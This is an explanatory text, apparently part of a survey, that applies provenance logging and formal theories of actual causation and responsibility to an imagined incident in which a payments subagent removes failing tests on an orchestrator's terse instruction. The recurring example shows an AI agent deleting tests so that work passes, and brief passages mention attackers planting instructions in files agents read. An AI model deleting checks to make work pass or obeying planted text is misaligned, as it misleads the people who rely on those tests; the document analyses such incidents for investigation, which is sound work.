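Some dependences leave no link in the log even when a tool tracks both kinds. Suppose a variable x starts at 0, and the program changes it unless the input s is 10. If s is 10, the line that changes x never runs, so the log has no step connecting s with x, even though x stayed at 0 because s was 10. Changing s reveals the dependence. Bao and colleagues handled such cases by rewriting the program beforehand.

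Running everything twice on every computer in a company takes a lot of computing power. *MCI* (Kwon, Wang and colleagues, 2018) does the second run in the laboratory instead, using LDX to learn how each application's system calls depend on one another in typical tasks. After an incident, it matches those patterns against ordinary logs. In the worst cases, 8.3% of the reported dependences were false and the method missed 5.2% of the real ones.

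A comparison of four approaches used an imagined theft. An employee opens three confidential files in a text editor and copies some lines from the second. He then copies lines from the third, which replace the earlier ones on the clipboard, and pastes the new lines into an encrypted file.

| Method | Confidential files linked to the encrypted file |
|---|---|
| Ordinary system log | All three |
| BEEP | The second and third |
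| TaintGrind | None |
| LDX | The third |

BEEP kept the second file because the editor had stored its text in the same place in memory. TaintGrind lost track of the third file when the encryption program looked up values in a table.

*PalanTír* (Zeng, Zhang and Liang, 2022) went back to links but followed them through individual processor instructions, using a recording feature of modern chips. This needs no changes to the programs and slowed common Linux applications by 3.7% on average. Zeng et al. also note that methods based on learned patterns, such as MCI, have trouble when several programs run at once and their log entries interleave. Agents working in parallel would presumably cause the same trouble.

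### A language model depends on everything it reads

The assumption that every output depends on every earlier input is a cautious overestimate for most software, but close to a theorem for a language model. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard transformer models, two different prompts almost surely produce different internal states at the last token, which the model uses to choose the next token. Exceptions require weights that random initialisation and ordinary training have zero probability of reaching. Billions of comparisons on six models revealed no exceptions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from internal states to next-token probabilities.

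So if someone had changed one word in a part of the guide about code formatting, the probabilities for the payments subagent's next token would have been slightly different. A complete dependency graph therefore has an arrow from every text in the context to everything the subagent wrote afterwards. This graph satisfies Cheney's assumption, at least for the context, but an investigator can learn almost nothing from it.

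BEEP's method for reducing the number of links does not carry over to agents either. A web browser can handle one request without using the previous one, but an agent's program normally gives the model the accumulated context again on each pass through the loop.

However, a different internal state can still lead to the same action. The sampler turns the probabilities into a single token, and many slightly different sets of probabilities yield the same one. By Kwon, Kim and colleagues' definition, every word in the context is a strong cause of the model's state but may be a weak cause of the deletion, or no cause at all. *ContextCite* (2024) provides evidence that most text in the context has little effect on the response. The method removes random sets of sentences from a model's context and measures how the probability of its original response changes. In summarising and question-answering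 tasks with the model Llama-3-8B, a few sources were often enough to explain a given statement, even when the context contained many.

Designers of secure agents face the same problem when they label each text by its source to keep untrusted material from triggering sensitive actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that the only safe label for a model's output at present is the union of the labels on all its inputs, so before long every piece of data carries every label. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, deliberately accepts such overestimates. If a command downloads a script and runs it, every file the command writes gets the download's untrusted label.

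*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a method by Siddiqui and colleagues for getting narrower labels. The method identifies which messages influenced a response, then has the model write a new response from those messages alone. The discarded messages can affect the new response only through the choice of what to discard. This is useful for security, but it replaces the original response without explaining it. Someone who wants to know why the payments subagent removed the tests still needs an account of the original run.

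*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three other directions. Labels could record how much influence each input had, as in *GIF* (2026), which estimates how strongly small changes to each part of the context shift the model's output. Researchers could also trace the computation inside the model. Finally, they could remove or alter inputs and measure the effect on the distribution of the agent's actions. This adapts LDX's method to a system that behaves differently from run to run.

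Some tools infer influence from the stored record. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026) builds what it calls an influence graph from the order of an agent's events and four linking rules, one of which joins a write to a stored item with a later read of it. Such a link establishes an opportunity for influence, which is close to PROV's broad sense of the word. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares texts by meaning, so it can recognise a source after an agent has paraphrased it. It also looks for influence on the agent's decisions. On 400 test scenarios it scored 0.928 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed flows and false alarms, against 0.522 for a system based on labels. The same team built the scenarios and the tool, so the score may be lower on other agents' logs.

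### Both errors in the payments case

If the software records a link for every text in the agent's context, an investigator will overlook fewer causes, but the log will also include more texts that had no influence on the objective.

Suppose the orchestrator had sent the subagent a second message, "the release is version 4.2", before the subagent removed the first test. The log would link this message to the subagent's run just as it links the original six-word message. Now suppose someone re-runs the subagent from the point where the second message arrived, with the same sampling noise but without that message, and the subagent removes the same tests. This suggests that the second message had no effect on the removal. It may have had an effect if some other text caused the same removal in its absence, but that seems unlikely for a message that only gives a version number.

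Influence can also occur without a link. Suppose the company also runs a reviewer agent that warns other agents when they are about to delete useful tests, but that evening the reviewer crashed before sending anything. If a warning would have stopped the subagent, the crash contributed to the removal, yet there is no link because there was no message. Lamport's ordering gives the wrong answer here too. It covers only effects that messages carry, so it treats the crash and the removal as concurrent and rules out any influence.

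Better logging would record the crash, but it could not record a warning that nobody sent. The investigator has to think of the warning first and can then test its effect by inserting it and rerunning the subagent. Many other messages would also have saved the tests, including one from the finance department, but nobody would list the absence of each as a cause. The reviewer's silence matters because the company had assigned it to send such warnings, and a log of sent messages may not show that assignment.

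## Testing whether a message was an actual cause

To decide which of several acts caused an injury, courts most often use the but-for test, under which an act caused the injury if the injury would not have happened without it. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, finds the same idea in a 1748 remark by David Hume. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, states the test for structural causal models, where X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y if X and Y actually had those values and setting X to some other value would have changed Y.

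Suppose that, with the same sampling noise, the payments subagent would have kept the tests if the orchestrator had asked it to repair the code, and would also have kept them if the guide had not mentioned flaky tests. Then the orchestrator's message and the guide's line are both but-for causes of the subagent's objective. Most outcomes likewise have many but-for causes.

### When a backup is present

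The but-for test fails when something else would have produced the same outcome. Hitchcock dates the discovery of this problem to 1925 at the latest. This can happen in two ways, and the payments case has a version of each.

In overdetermination, two or more causes are present and each would have been enough alone. For example, the orchestrator might write "remove the failing payments tests", while the guide, which the subagent also reads at the start, includes an instruction to remove failing tests. The subagent would have adopted the objective from either text, so removing only one of them would not change the objective. Neither text passes the counterfactual test, and the objective therefore appears to have no cause, even though both texts contain explicit instructions for it.

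In preemption, one cause produces the outcome before a backup can do so. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. Suppose the guide is a file that the subagent opens partway through the run. The subagent reads the message, decides to remove the tests, and then opens the guide, which would have given it the same objective. The message caused the subagent to adopt the objective, but it fails the but-for test because the guide would have led to the same outcome. The order of events in the log may not identify the cause either, because if the subagent deletes the first test after opening the guide, both texts come before the deletion.

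### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl published a definition of actual causation in 2001 that handles both cases, and revised it in 2005. Halpern alone revised it again in 2015. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls these definitions "by far the most influential accounts of causation" and formulates twelve competing definitions, one of which is equivalent to the 2015 version.

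The idea is to apply the but-for test while holding some other facts fixed. In the 2015 version, one may hold other variables only at the values they actually had. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ, in a given model with exogenous values u, if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of variables, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′ for X, such that φ fails when someone sets X to x′ and holds W at w. In symbols, (model, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
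- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

X can be one variable or several together. If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is an actual cause. AC3 excludes unnecessary variables from a cause. Halpern notes that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. When a cause consists of several variables, he calls each of them "part of a cause".

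Only endogenous variables can be causes under this definition. The guide was exogenous in the earlier model of the payments case, so it must be made endogenous. A new equation sets the guide to whatever the developers decided to write, and their decision becomes the exogenous variable.

Let M be 1 if the message calls for removing the tests and 0 if it doesn't mention removing them, and define G the same way for the guide. O is 1 if the subagent pursues removal. In all the variants, M = 1 and G = 1, and the sampling noise stays fixed.

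```
Both necessary:   O = M and G

Either enough:    O = M or G

Message first:    FromM = M
                  FromG = G and not FromM
                  O = FromM or FromG
```

FromM means that the subagent takes its objective from the message, and FromG means that it takes its objective from the guide. The equation for FromG represents the preemption by allowing the guide to supply the objective only if the message has not already done so.

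When either text is enough, the message alone fails AC2. Setting M to 0 leaves O at 1 whether or not G is held at 1, and G = 1 is the only other fact that can be held fixed. The guide alone fails for the same reason. Setting both M and G to 0 gives O = 0, so the pair satisfies AC2. The pair also satisfies AC3, because neither text satisfies AC2 alone. The cause is therefore the pair, and each instruction is part of it.

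In the message-first variant, the actual values are FromM = 1 and FromG = 0. If we set M to 0 and hold FromG at 0, FromM and O both become 0, so the message is an actual cause. Setting G to 0 leaves O at 1 because FromM is still 1, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values. The guide is not part of a cause either, because AC3 rules out the pair of message and guide when the message alone is enough.

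### The earlier version

The 2001 and 2005 versions also allow other variables to take values they did not have. To test the message when either text alone is enough, we can suppose that the guide was silent (G = 0). The objective then depends on the message (O is 1 if M is 1 and 0 if M is 0), so the message is a cause. By the same argument, the guide is also a cause.

A further condition, AC2(b), limits this freedom. Without it, the guide would also count as a cause in the message-first variant, because the objective depends on the guide when M is set to 0. AC2(b) requires that the outcome still occur when X has its actual value and the other variables have their supposed values, even if any of the remaining variables are returned to their actual values. In the message-first variant, FromG was actually 0. With M at 0 and FromG returned to 0, the subagent has no removal objective even though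 G is 1, so the guide fails AC2(b).

| Variant | But-for test | Halpern-Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Halpern-Pearl, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both necessary | Message and guide, each a cause | Message and guide, each a cause | Message and guide, each a cause |
| Either enough | No cause | Message and guide, each a cause | The pair is the cause, and each is part of it |
| Message first | No cause | Message | Message |

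The earlier versions fit ordinary speech better when either text is enough, since most people would call both instructions causes. But they also count both as causes when both are necessary, and an engineer who wants to stop the removals needs to know which situation it is. Editing either text would have saved the tests if both were necessary, but someone would have had to edit both if either was enough. The 2015 version distinguishes the two situations, which Halpern counts in its favour. He also says that what people call causes in everyday language often correspond to parts of causes in his definition, so some of the disagreement is about words.

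Halpern proved that anything the 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition makes part of a cause is also a cause under the earlier versions, but some causes under the earlier versions are not part of any cause under the 2015 one. In one of his examples, a candidate wins an election 17–2. If the ballot also lists a third candidate who gets no votes, the earlier versions count each of the two votes for the loser as a cause of the winner's victory. They allow the supposition that eight of the winner's supporters had switched to the third candidate, making the count 9–2–8. If one of the loser's voters had then switched to the third candidate too, the result would have been a tie. The 2015 version does not allow this supposition, because those eight people did not switch. For agents, the stricter version offers some protection against finding influence by imagining a run very different from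 the one that took place.

### The NESS test

Legal theorists have their own fix for the but-for test, which Hart and Honoré described and Wright developed into the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. As Halpern reads it, A is a cause of B if some set of events that all occurred, including A, is sufficient for B but is not sufficient without A.

When either text is enough, the message alone is a sufficient set, and removing it leaves the empty set, which is not sufficient. The message is therefore a cause, and so is the guide by the same reasoning. When both texts are necessary, the sufficient set contains both, and removing either one makes it insufficient, so both are causes. The earlier versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition give the same results.

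Preemption is harder. In an example Wright discusses, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking together look sufficient for death, and the drinking alone does not, so the test seems to make the poisoning a cause. Wright answers that the poison would have been a cause only if Pamela had been alive when it took effect. She wasn't, so the set can't include that condition.

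Halpern objects that the set was already sufficient without this addition. If someone poisons the tea and Pamela drinks it, either the poison kills her or she is already dead when it takes effect. He also asks where the additions would stop, since the set would then need to include that Pamela is not immune to the poison and that nobody gives her an antidote.

The message-first subagent raises the same difficulty. Whenever the guide calls for removal, the subagent pursues removal, because of either the message or the guide. If "sufficient" means only that, the guide is a cause. To exclude it, the definition would have to count the guide as sufficient only if the subagent pursues removal because it settled its objective from the guide. Describing that process takes equations much like the ones above. Halpern expects any precise definition of sufficiency to require something similar.

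The NESS test suggests a different experiment from the but-for test. A but-for experiment removes one text and leaves the rest of the context in place. A NESS experiment would give the subagent only a small set of the texts and check whether they are enough to produce the objective. When either of two instructions is sufficient, removing one doesn't change the objective, but the NESS experiment would show that each can produce it alone.

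### Verdicts depend on the variables

An investigator can change the verdict by describing the same situation with more variables. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. Translated to the case where either text is enough, his three models look like this:

| Extra variables | Equation for the objective | Cause under the 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|
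| None | O = M or G | The pair |
| OnlyM = M and not G; OnlyG = G and not M; Both = M and G | O = OnlyM or OnlyG or Both | The message and the guide, each a cause |
| OnlyG = G and not M | O = M or OnlyG | The message alone |

All three models predict the same objective for every combination of message and guide. The verdicts differ because each extra variable adds another fact that can be held fixed. In the last model, setting M to 0 while holding OnlyG at 0 makes the objective disappear. Halpern considers this a strength, because including the extra variables signals the modeller's interest in how the outcome came about, and the answer reflects that interest.

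The objection is that people ordinarily treat causation as a fact about the world. If a company asks whether its orchestrator caused the removal, "it depends on your variables" sounds evasive, and a party to a dispute could pick the model that favors its side.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that judgments of actual causation are partly subjective, but hold that once someone has chosen the variables, the world determines the equations, and experiments can check them. So two investigators who disagree about "the cause" of the subagent's objective should still agree on what the subagent would have done if it had received a different message.

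They also propose rules for criticising a choice of variables. One is that the values of different variables must not be logically related. For example, "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" cannot be separate variables, because the second cannot be true while the first is false. This rule gives grounds for rejecting the last model in the table if OnlyG is just shorthand for "the guide called for removal and the message did not". In that case, the test for the message requires a contradiction: a run in which the guide called for removal, the message did not, and OnlyG is 0.

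The message-first model has almost the same equations, but there FromG stands for an event in the run, in which the subagent settles its objective from the guide. In principle, one could prevent that event without changing either text. A claim of preemption therefore needs evidence of such an event. Halpern illustrates the general point with a shooting. To show that one gunman's bullet killed the victim and the other's did not, a lawyer points to something that would have been different if the other bullet had killed the victim, such as the side the bullet entered from. For the subagent, this evidence could be a plan to remove the tests, written before it opened the guide, although a stated plan is not conclusive evidence of the objective.

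The possible values of each variable also matter. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss soldiers who hear a sergeant and a major both order them to march, and who would obey the major if the orders conflicted. A model in which each officer either orders a march or stays silent cannot represent the major's priority. Each officer's variable needs a third value for some other order.

Agents often have such priorities. Suppose the subagent follows the message whenever it conflicts with the guide, and follows the guide only when the message contains no instruction. Each text can contain "remove", "keep" or no instruction, and in this case both contain "remove". The message is then a but-for cause, because changing it to "keep" would have saved the tests, and the guide isn't a cause. If the only options are "remove" and no instruction, the same texts give O = M or G, and the message and guide together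 are the cause.

This also shows that a causal claim can be incomplete if it doesn't state the alternative. The message saying "remove" caused the objective if the alternative is a message saying "keep", but not if the alternative is no message. Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition*, finds it plausible that all claims of actual causation are contrastive in this way. In his example, a patient recovers after two doses of a medicine, but one dose would have been enough. Taking two doses caused the recovery if the alternative is no doses, but not if the alternative is one. Deleting a message and replacing it with the opposite instruction therefore test different claims, so the two experiments can give different results and both be correct.

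Some philosophers want to avoid making causation relative to a model. One strategy, which Fenton-Glynn describes, is to call something an actual cause outright if it is a cause in at least one appropriate model. An appropriate model must at least imply no false counterfactuals. The verdict is then no longer relative to a single model, but it still depends on which models are appropriate, which Hitchcock lists as an open question. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest checking whether the verdict stops changing as one adds variables. They think that inserting steps along an existing path usually makes no difference, but that adding a new path can. Adding FromM and FromG to the payments model creates a new path, on which the message blocks the guide.

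Findings about what caused an agent's objective depend on which variables the investigator chooses, which seems tolerable as long as the investigator states them. Omitting a variable is a more serious danger. If the model's weights are exogenous, as they usually are when someone studies a single run, no analysis of that run can show that the model's dispositions caused the objective, however strong they were, because it treats the weights as a background condition, like the oxygen around a fire.

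### When the subagent is random

The analysis so far holds the sampling noise fixed, which makes the subagent deterministic. In practice, nobody knows the noise. Suppose repeated runs show that a message raises the chance that the subagent pursues the objective from 0.2 to 0.7, and that in the run under investigation the orchestrator sent the message and the subagent pursued the objective.

One approach keeps the deterministic definition and treats the noise as an unknown exogenous variable. Halpern suggests assigning probabilities to the exogenous values and then calculating the probability that A was a cause of B. Of 100 runs with the message, about 70 have the objective, and about 20 would have it without the message. By the same arithmetic as for the rates with and without the guide's line, the message was a but-for cause in at least 50 of the 70 runs, and possibly in all of them. So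 the probability that the message was a but-for cause in the run under investigation is at least 5/7, or about 71%.

This assumes there is a fact about what the same noise would have produced after a different message. If the randomness is genuine chance, there may be no such fact, in which case the deterministic definition doesn't apply. Without the message, the subagent would have had a 0.2 chance of having the objective, so it isn't true that it would have lacked it.

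Fenton-Glynn shows that the natural fix, defining a cause as something that raises the probability of its effect, excludes some causes and includes some non-causes. In his example, two mafia bosses independently order the killing of a police chief. Corleone sends Sonny, who will shoot with probability 0.9 and, if he shoots, will kill with probability 0.5. Barzini sends Turk, who arrives later and can shoot only if Sonny does not. In that case, Turk will shoot with probability 0.9 and, if he shoots, will kill with probability 0.9.

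```
Both orders:              0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.531
Without Corleone's order: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
Without Barzini's order:  0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45
```

Sonny in fact shoots and kills the chief. Corleone's order caused the death, even though it lowered the chance of it from 0.81 to 0.531 by putting a poor marksman in place of a good one. Barzini's order did not cause the death, although it raised the chance from 0.45 to 0.531.

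Fenton-Glynn's definition replaces what would have happened, in the original Halpern-Pearl definition, with a comparison of chances. As before, one divides the endogenous variables into W, whose values one may choose, and Z, which contains the candidate cause X and the rest. The main condition compares two chances of the outcome φ, for some choice of values for W and some alternative value x′ for X:

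```
p(S) = chance of φ if someone sets X to x, W to the chosen values,
       and the variables in S to their actual values
q    = chance of φ if someone sets X to x′ and W to the chosen values
```

The condition holds if p(S) > q for every subset S of Z, including the empty one. In words, X = x must make the outcome more likely than the alternative would, no matter which variables in Z, if any, are reset to their actual values.

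Corleone's order passes the test. If we hold fixed that Turk does not shoot, the order raises the chance of death from about 0 to 0.45, and including the fact that Sonny shot raises it further. Barzini's order fails because it can affect the chance of death only through Turk. Once we include the fact that Turk did not shoot, the order makes no difference.

In a model with only the message and the objective, the message that raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.7 also passes. It therefore counts as a cause in all 70 of the 100 runs that have both the message and the objective, while the deterministic approach can guarantee this for only 50. The verdict would be the same if the message raised the chance from 0.69 to 0.70, so a report that calls a message a cause in this sense should also give the two chances.

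Adding a variable for what the subagent did along the way can change the verdict for a particular run. Suppose the message works only by making the subagent likelier to open the guide. With the message it opens the guide in 62.5% of runs, and without the message it never does. Once it has opened the guide it always pursues removal, and otherwise it does so with probability 0.2. The total with the message is again 0.7:

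0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.7

In 7.5 of every 100 runs with the message, the subagent never opened the guide but removed the tests anyway. If "opened the guide" is returned to its actual value in these runs, which is no, the chance of the objective is 0.2 with or without the message. So the message was not a cause of the objective, even though it raised the chance of the objective and the objective occurred. A reader could identify these runs from a good trace, because it records whether the subagent opened the guide.

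Fenton-Glynn's definition requires the probabilities in the model to be the true chances. Unlike most systems, a language model computes its next-token probabilities explicitly, but nobody can read the chance of an objective over a long run directly from them, so it has to be estimated from repeated runs. Because the definition extends the original version rather than the 2015 one, two instructions that are each sufficient on their own both count as causes.

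### Why people pick out one cause

Under these definitions, an event usually has many causes, but someone investigating an odd subagent generally wants to name one. Halpern and Hitchcock explain this choice by what people consider normal. They cite the psychologists Kahneman and Miller, who observed that when people imagine an event turning out differently, they tend to change something exceptional that led to it rather than something routine. A fire needs oxygen, but people don't call oxygen the cause unless its presence was unusual.

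Normality also has a formal justification. Suppose an assassin decides at the last moment not to poison a man's coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, puts an antidote in it. The man survives if the assassin holds back or the bodyguard acts, which has the same form as O = M or G. A definition that uses only the equations must therefore treat the antidote like one of two sufficient instructions. Under the 2015 version, the antidote is part of a cause, but most people would say it had nothing to do with the man's survival.

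To separate such cases, Halpern and Hitchcock rank possible situations by how normal they are. An alternative situation can establish a cause only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. The situation in which the assassin uses the poison and the bodyguard does nothing is too abnormal on a reasonable ranking, so the antidote does not count as a cause.

The same filter applies to omissions. In their hospital example, a patient stays ill because none of 100 doctors treated him, although only one had been assigned to him. Treatment by the assigned doctor would have been more normal than what happened, and treatment by any other doctor less normal, so only the assigned doctor's omission is a cause. Likewise, the crashed reviewer agent's silence is a cause but the finance department's is not, because a warning from the reviewer would have been more normal than what happened and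 a warning from finance less normal.

Several kinds of norm affect these causal judgments, including statistical frequency, morality, institutional rules and how parts are supposed to function. In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser, people read about a university department that allowed administrative assistants, but not professors, to take pens. They were more likely to say that a professor had caused a problem by taking a pen than that an assistant had, even when the situations were otherwise similar.

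In the original payments case, suppose the message, the cost rule and the guide's line about flaky tests were all but-for causes. People would probably overlook the cost rule because it is in every agent's prompt. If the orchestrator normally writes detailed instructions and sent six words this time, they would blame the message. If it sends the same six words every evening and a developer added the guide's line yesterday, they would blame the line. The equations are identical in both situations. Calling the message "the" cause therefore involves a judgment about how orchestrators ought to write, or usually do, which no experiment on the subagent would reveal.

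Malice can further change which events are selected as causes. In Halpern's legal example, Anne negligently spills petrol. If Bob carelessly drops a cigarette in it, her spill is a cause of the fire, but if he throws the cigarette in deliberately, the law no longer treats her spill as a cause. By analogy, if an attacker had planted the line in the guide, a court might not treat the orchestrator's terse message as a cause, even though the subagent read the same words.

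The modeller has a lot of freedom in ranking situations by normality. Halpern and Hitchcock admit that one can defeat any causal claim by ranking the actual situation as more normal than every alternative that would support it. The ranking can also interfere with how the definition handles preemption. Under the 2015 version, the message counts as a cause in the message-first variant because of an imagined run in which the message is silent, the guide calls for removal, and the subagent still does not take its objective from the guide. If subagents nearly always follow the guide, that run is abnormal, and the filter would discard the comparison that identified the message as a cause. Fenton-Glynn notes that Halpern, and separately Blanchard and Schaffer, have questioned whether the definition needs the filter.

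Halpern and Hitchcock reply that laws, contracts and observed frequencies all constrain norms, so norms are not arbitrary. A company that runs agents could write down, before any incident, how orchestrators should phrase tasks and which agents must issue warnings. An investigator could then list all the actual causes before applying these norms, so that anyone who disputes the norms can still use the list.

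## Dividing responsibility among several instructions

A list of actual causes doesn't show how much each one mattered. The orchestrator's message is on the list whether it alone produced the subagent's objective or was one of twenty texts that would each have been enough. People who investigate an incident usually want to know the difference, and two common measures of it are the degree of responsibility, from the theory of actual causation, and the Shapley value, from game theory. The two can differ for the same run because only the Shapley value divides a total among the texts.

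### How close a cause was to being decisive

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern begin with an election that Mr B wins against Mr G by 11 votes to 0. Under the early Halpern-Pearl definition, each of the eleven votes is a cause of the victory, although changing any one of them alone would not have changed the result. Five other voters would have had to switch to Mr G for a given vote to become decisive. If Mr B had won by 6 votes to 5, each of his six votes would already have been decisive.

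The degree of responsibility is 0 for anything that did not cause the outcome. For a cause it is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the cause decisive. At 11–0, k is 5, so each voter has degree 1/6. At 6–5, k is 0, so each of the six winning voters has degree 1, and the five losing voters have degree 0.

In the payments case, if the subagent pursues removal only when both the message and the guide call for it, each text is already decisive and has degree 1. If either text is enough, the message becomes decisive only after one change, taking away the guide, so it has degree 1/2. The guide has degree 1/2 for the same reason.

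In cases of preemption, a cause's degree of responsibility can depend on which imagined runs an investigator allows. Suppose the subagent takes its objective from the message, but the guide would have supplied the same objective a moment later. The guide has degree 0 because it wasn't a cause. The message has degree 1 if the investigator may hold fixed the fact that the subagent did not take its objective from the guide, since keeping a fact as it was doesn't count as a change. But this requires imagining a run in which the subagent ignores the guide. If the investigator rules out such runs as unreasonable, the message's degree falls to 1/2, as Suzy's does in Chockler and Halpern's treatment of the rock-throwing example.

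An engineer can use the degree of responsibility to see how many edits would have prevented the objective. If three texts would each have produced it alone, each has degree 1/3, and preventing the objective would have required deleting all three. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) cites experiments by Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan in which people allocated responsibility in a way qualitatively similar to this measure.

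The degrees need not add up to one, because each separately measures how close one cause was to deciding the outcome, and several causes can be decisive at once. They add up to 11/6 for the eleven voters and to 6 for the six.

### Sharing out a total

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 for games in which players earn something together and have to divide it. Imagine that the contributors arrive one at a time in a random order, and credit each with the change in the result when it arrives. A contributor's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

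```
φ(i) = sum, over every set S of contributors without i, of
       |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!  ×  [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]
```

Here n is the number of contributors, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the result when only the contributors in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. In the payments example, v(S) could be 1 if the subagent pursues removal when only the texts in S call for it, and 0 otherwise.

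If either text is enough on its own, whichever arrives first gets the full credit of 1 and the other gets nothing. If both are necessary, the text that arrives second gets the full credit. Each text comes first in half the orders, so each text's average credit is 1/2 in both cases.

| How the objective arises | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Either text is enough | Message 1/2, guide 1/2 | Message 1/2, guide 1/2 |
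| Both texts are necessary | Message 1, guide 1 | Message 1/2, guide 1/2 |
| Either is enough, but the message acts first | Message 1 (or 1/2), guide 0 | Message 1/2, guide 1/2 |
| The message is necessary, along with either the guide or the cost rule | Message 1, guide 1/2, cost rule 1/2 | Message 2/3, guide 1/6, cost rule 1/6 |

Readers can't tell from two Shapley values of 1/2 whether saving the tests would have taken one edit or two. They also can't tell that the guide did nothing in the third row, because v depends only on which texts are present and not on how the objective came about.

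The degree of responsibility also has a limitation, because it can give the same score to a sole contributor and one of many. Chockler and Halpern compare a voter who decides an election 1–0 with one of the hundred who win it 100–99. Both have degree 1, although the second voter might fairly say that others voted the same way. Their Shapley values are 1 and 1/100, respectively. Halpern was already working on a definition that uses the Shapley value to separate such cases.

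Shapley values always add up to the difference between the result with all the contributors and the result with none. This property is called efficiency, and the total it fixes is often less than one. In an example from Mu and Najib's *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), two driverless cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, car 1 would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6. Mu and Najib define v(S) as the chance of a crash when the cars in S act as they did and the others do their best to prevent it:

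```
v(both) = 1    v(car 1) = 0.6    v(car 2) = 0.2    v(neither) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

Car 1:  ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
Car 2:  ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24
```

Car 1 gets the larger share because its brakes would probably have worked. The shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is assigned to neither car because they might have crashed even if both had braked. Similarly, if a subagent removes tests in 12% of runs when none of the texts calls for it, only the rest can be divided among the texts. The 12% comes from the model's dispositions, chance and whatever else is in the context.

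These figures concern chances in general, but the calculation also works for one recorded run. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) treats the actions in a run as the players. It estimates what would have happened if some of those actions had been different, using only values of the random noise that are consistent with what did happen. The credits add up to the combined effect of all the actions in that run.

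To divide responsibility, someone has to decide what it means for a contributor to be absent. Mu and Najib assume that an absent car does whatever makes a crash least likely. An absent instruction could be replaced with a blank or with the opposite instruction, and each instruction's share of responsibility may depend on which is used. The choice can also change whether the message counts as a cause at all.

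### Agents that act in turn

If an orchestrator had sent a different message, the subagent might have acted differently, and the orchestrator might then have responded to that. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies causation and responsibility in such sequences. In these decision processes, each agent sees only part of the situation at each step and chooses an action based on its information state, which is the information it uses to decide. The agents' actions and chance together determine the next situation. For a language-model agent, the information state is its context.

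They argue that the usual definitions give wrong results when an agent's action depends on earlier ones. In their first example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and does so whenever it is not already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance but not the second, and the victim dies. Saving the victim would require changing both decisions, because without the first dose the assassin would have given the second. The but-for test therefore counts his decision not to poison the water the second time as part of the cause of death.

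Triantafyllou and colleagues exclude this by requiring "counterfactual eligibility": an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined run. The assassin's second decision doesn't meet this requirement because he would have found clean water in that run.

In another example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine, and an assassin watches and poisons the other drink. The antidote goes into the water, the poison goes into the wine, and the victim dies. Halpern's 2015 definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the poison had stayed there. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead. A minimality requirement rules this out. Under it, a cause and the other actions fixed in the test must not contain a smaller combination that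 is enough to change the outcome. Here, changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim.

Their own definition starts with a smallest set of actions that, if changed, would have prevented the outcome. Actions the agents took with unchanged information form the cause. The rest form the contingency, the other changes under which the cause would have made a difference. The assassin's first dose is the cause, and his second decision is the contingency.

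This rule needs adapting for language models. If an orchestrator changes one word of a message, the subagent's context is different, so under a literal reading none of the subagent's later actions would be eligible. Someone would have to specify which differences in context matter.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also found a problem with applying the degree of responsibility to agents. Their version of Chockler and Halpern's measure gives an agent the largest value of m/k over the causes it takes part in, where m is the number of its actions in the cause and k is the total number of actions in the cause and contingency. Suppose an orchestrator tells a subagent to remove tests and would send the instruction again if the first message failed to go out. Preventing the removal would take two changes, so the orchestrator scores 1/2. An orchestrator that would have tried only once scores 1, so being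 prepared to resend the instruction halves the score.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a family of measures that leaves an agent's own contingency actions out of k, so both orchestrators score 1. The measures also take a weighted average of an agent's scores across all the causes of the outcome, counting zero for any cause it has no part in. The average therefore reflects how many of the causes involve the agent, which they treat as evidence of its power over the outcome.

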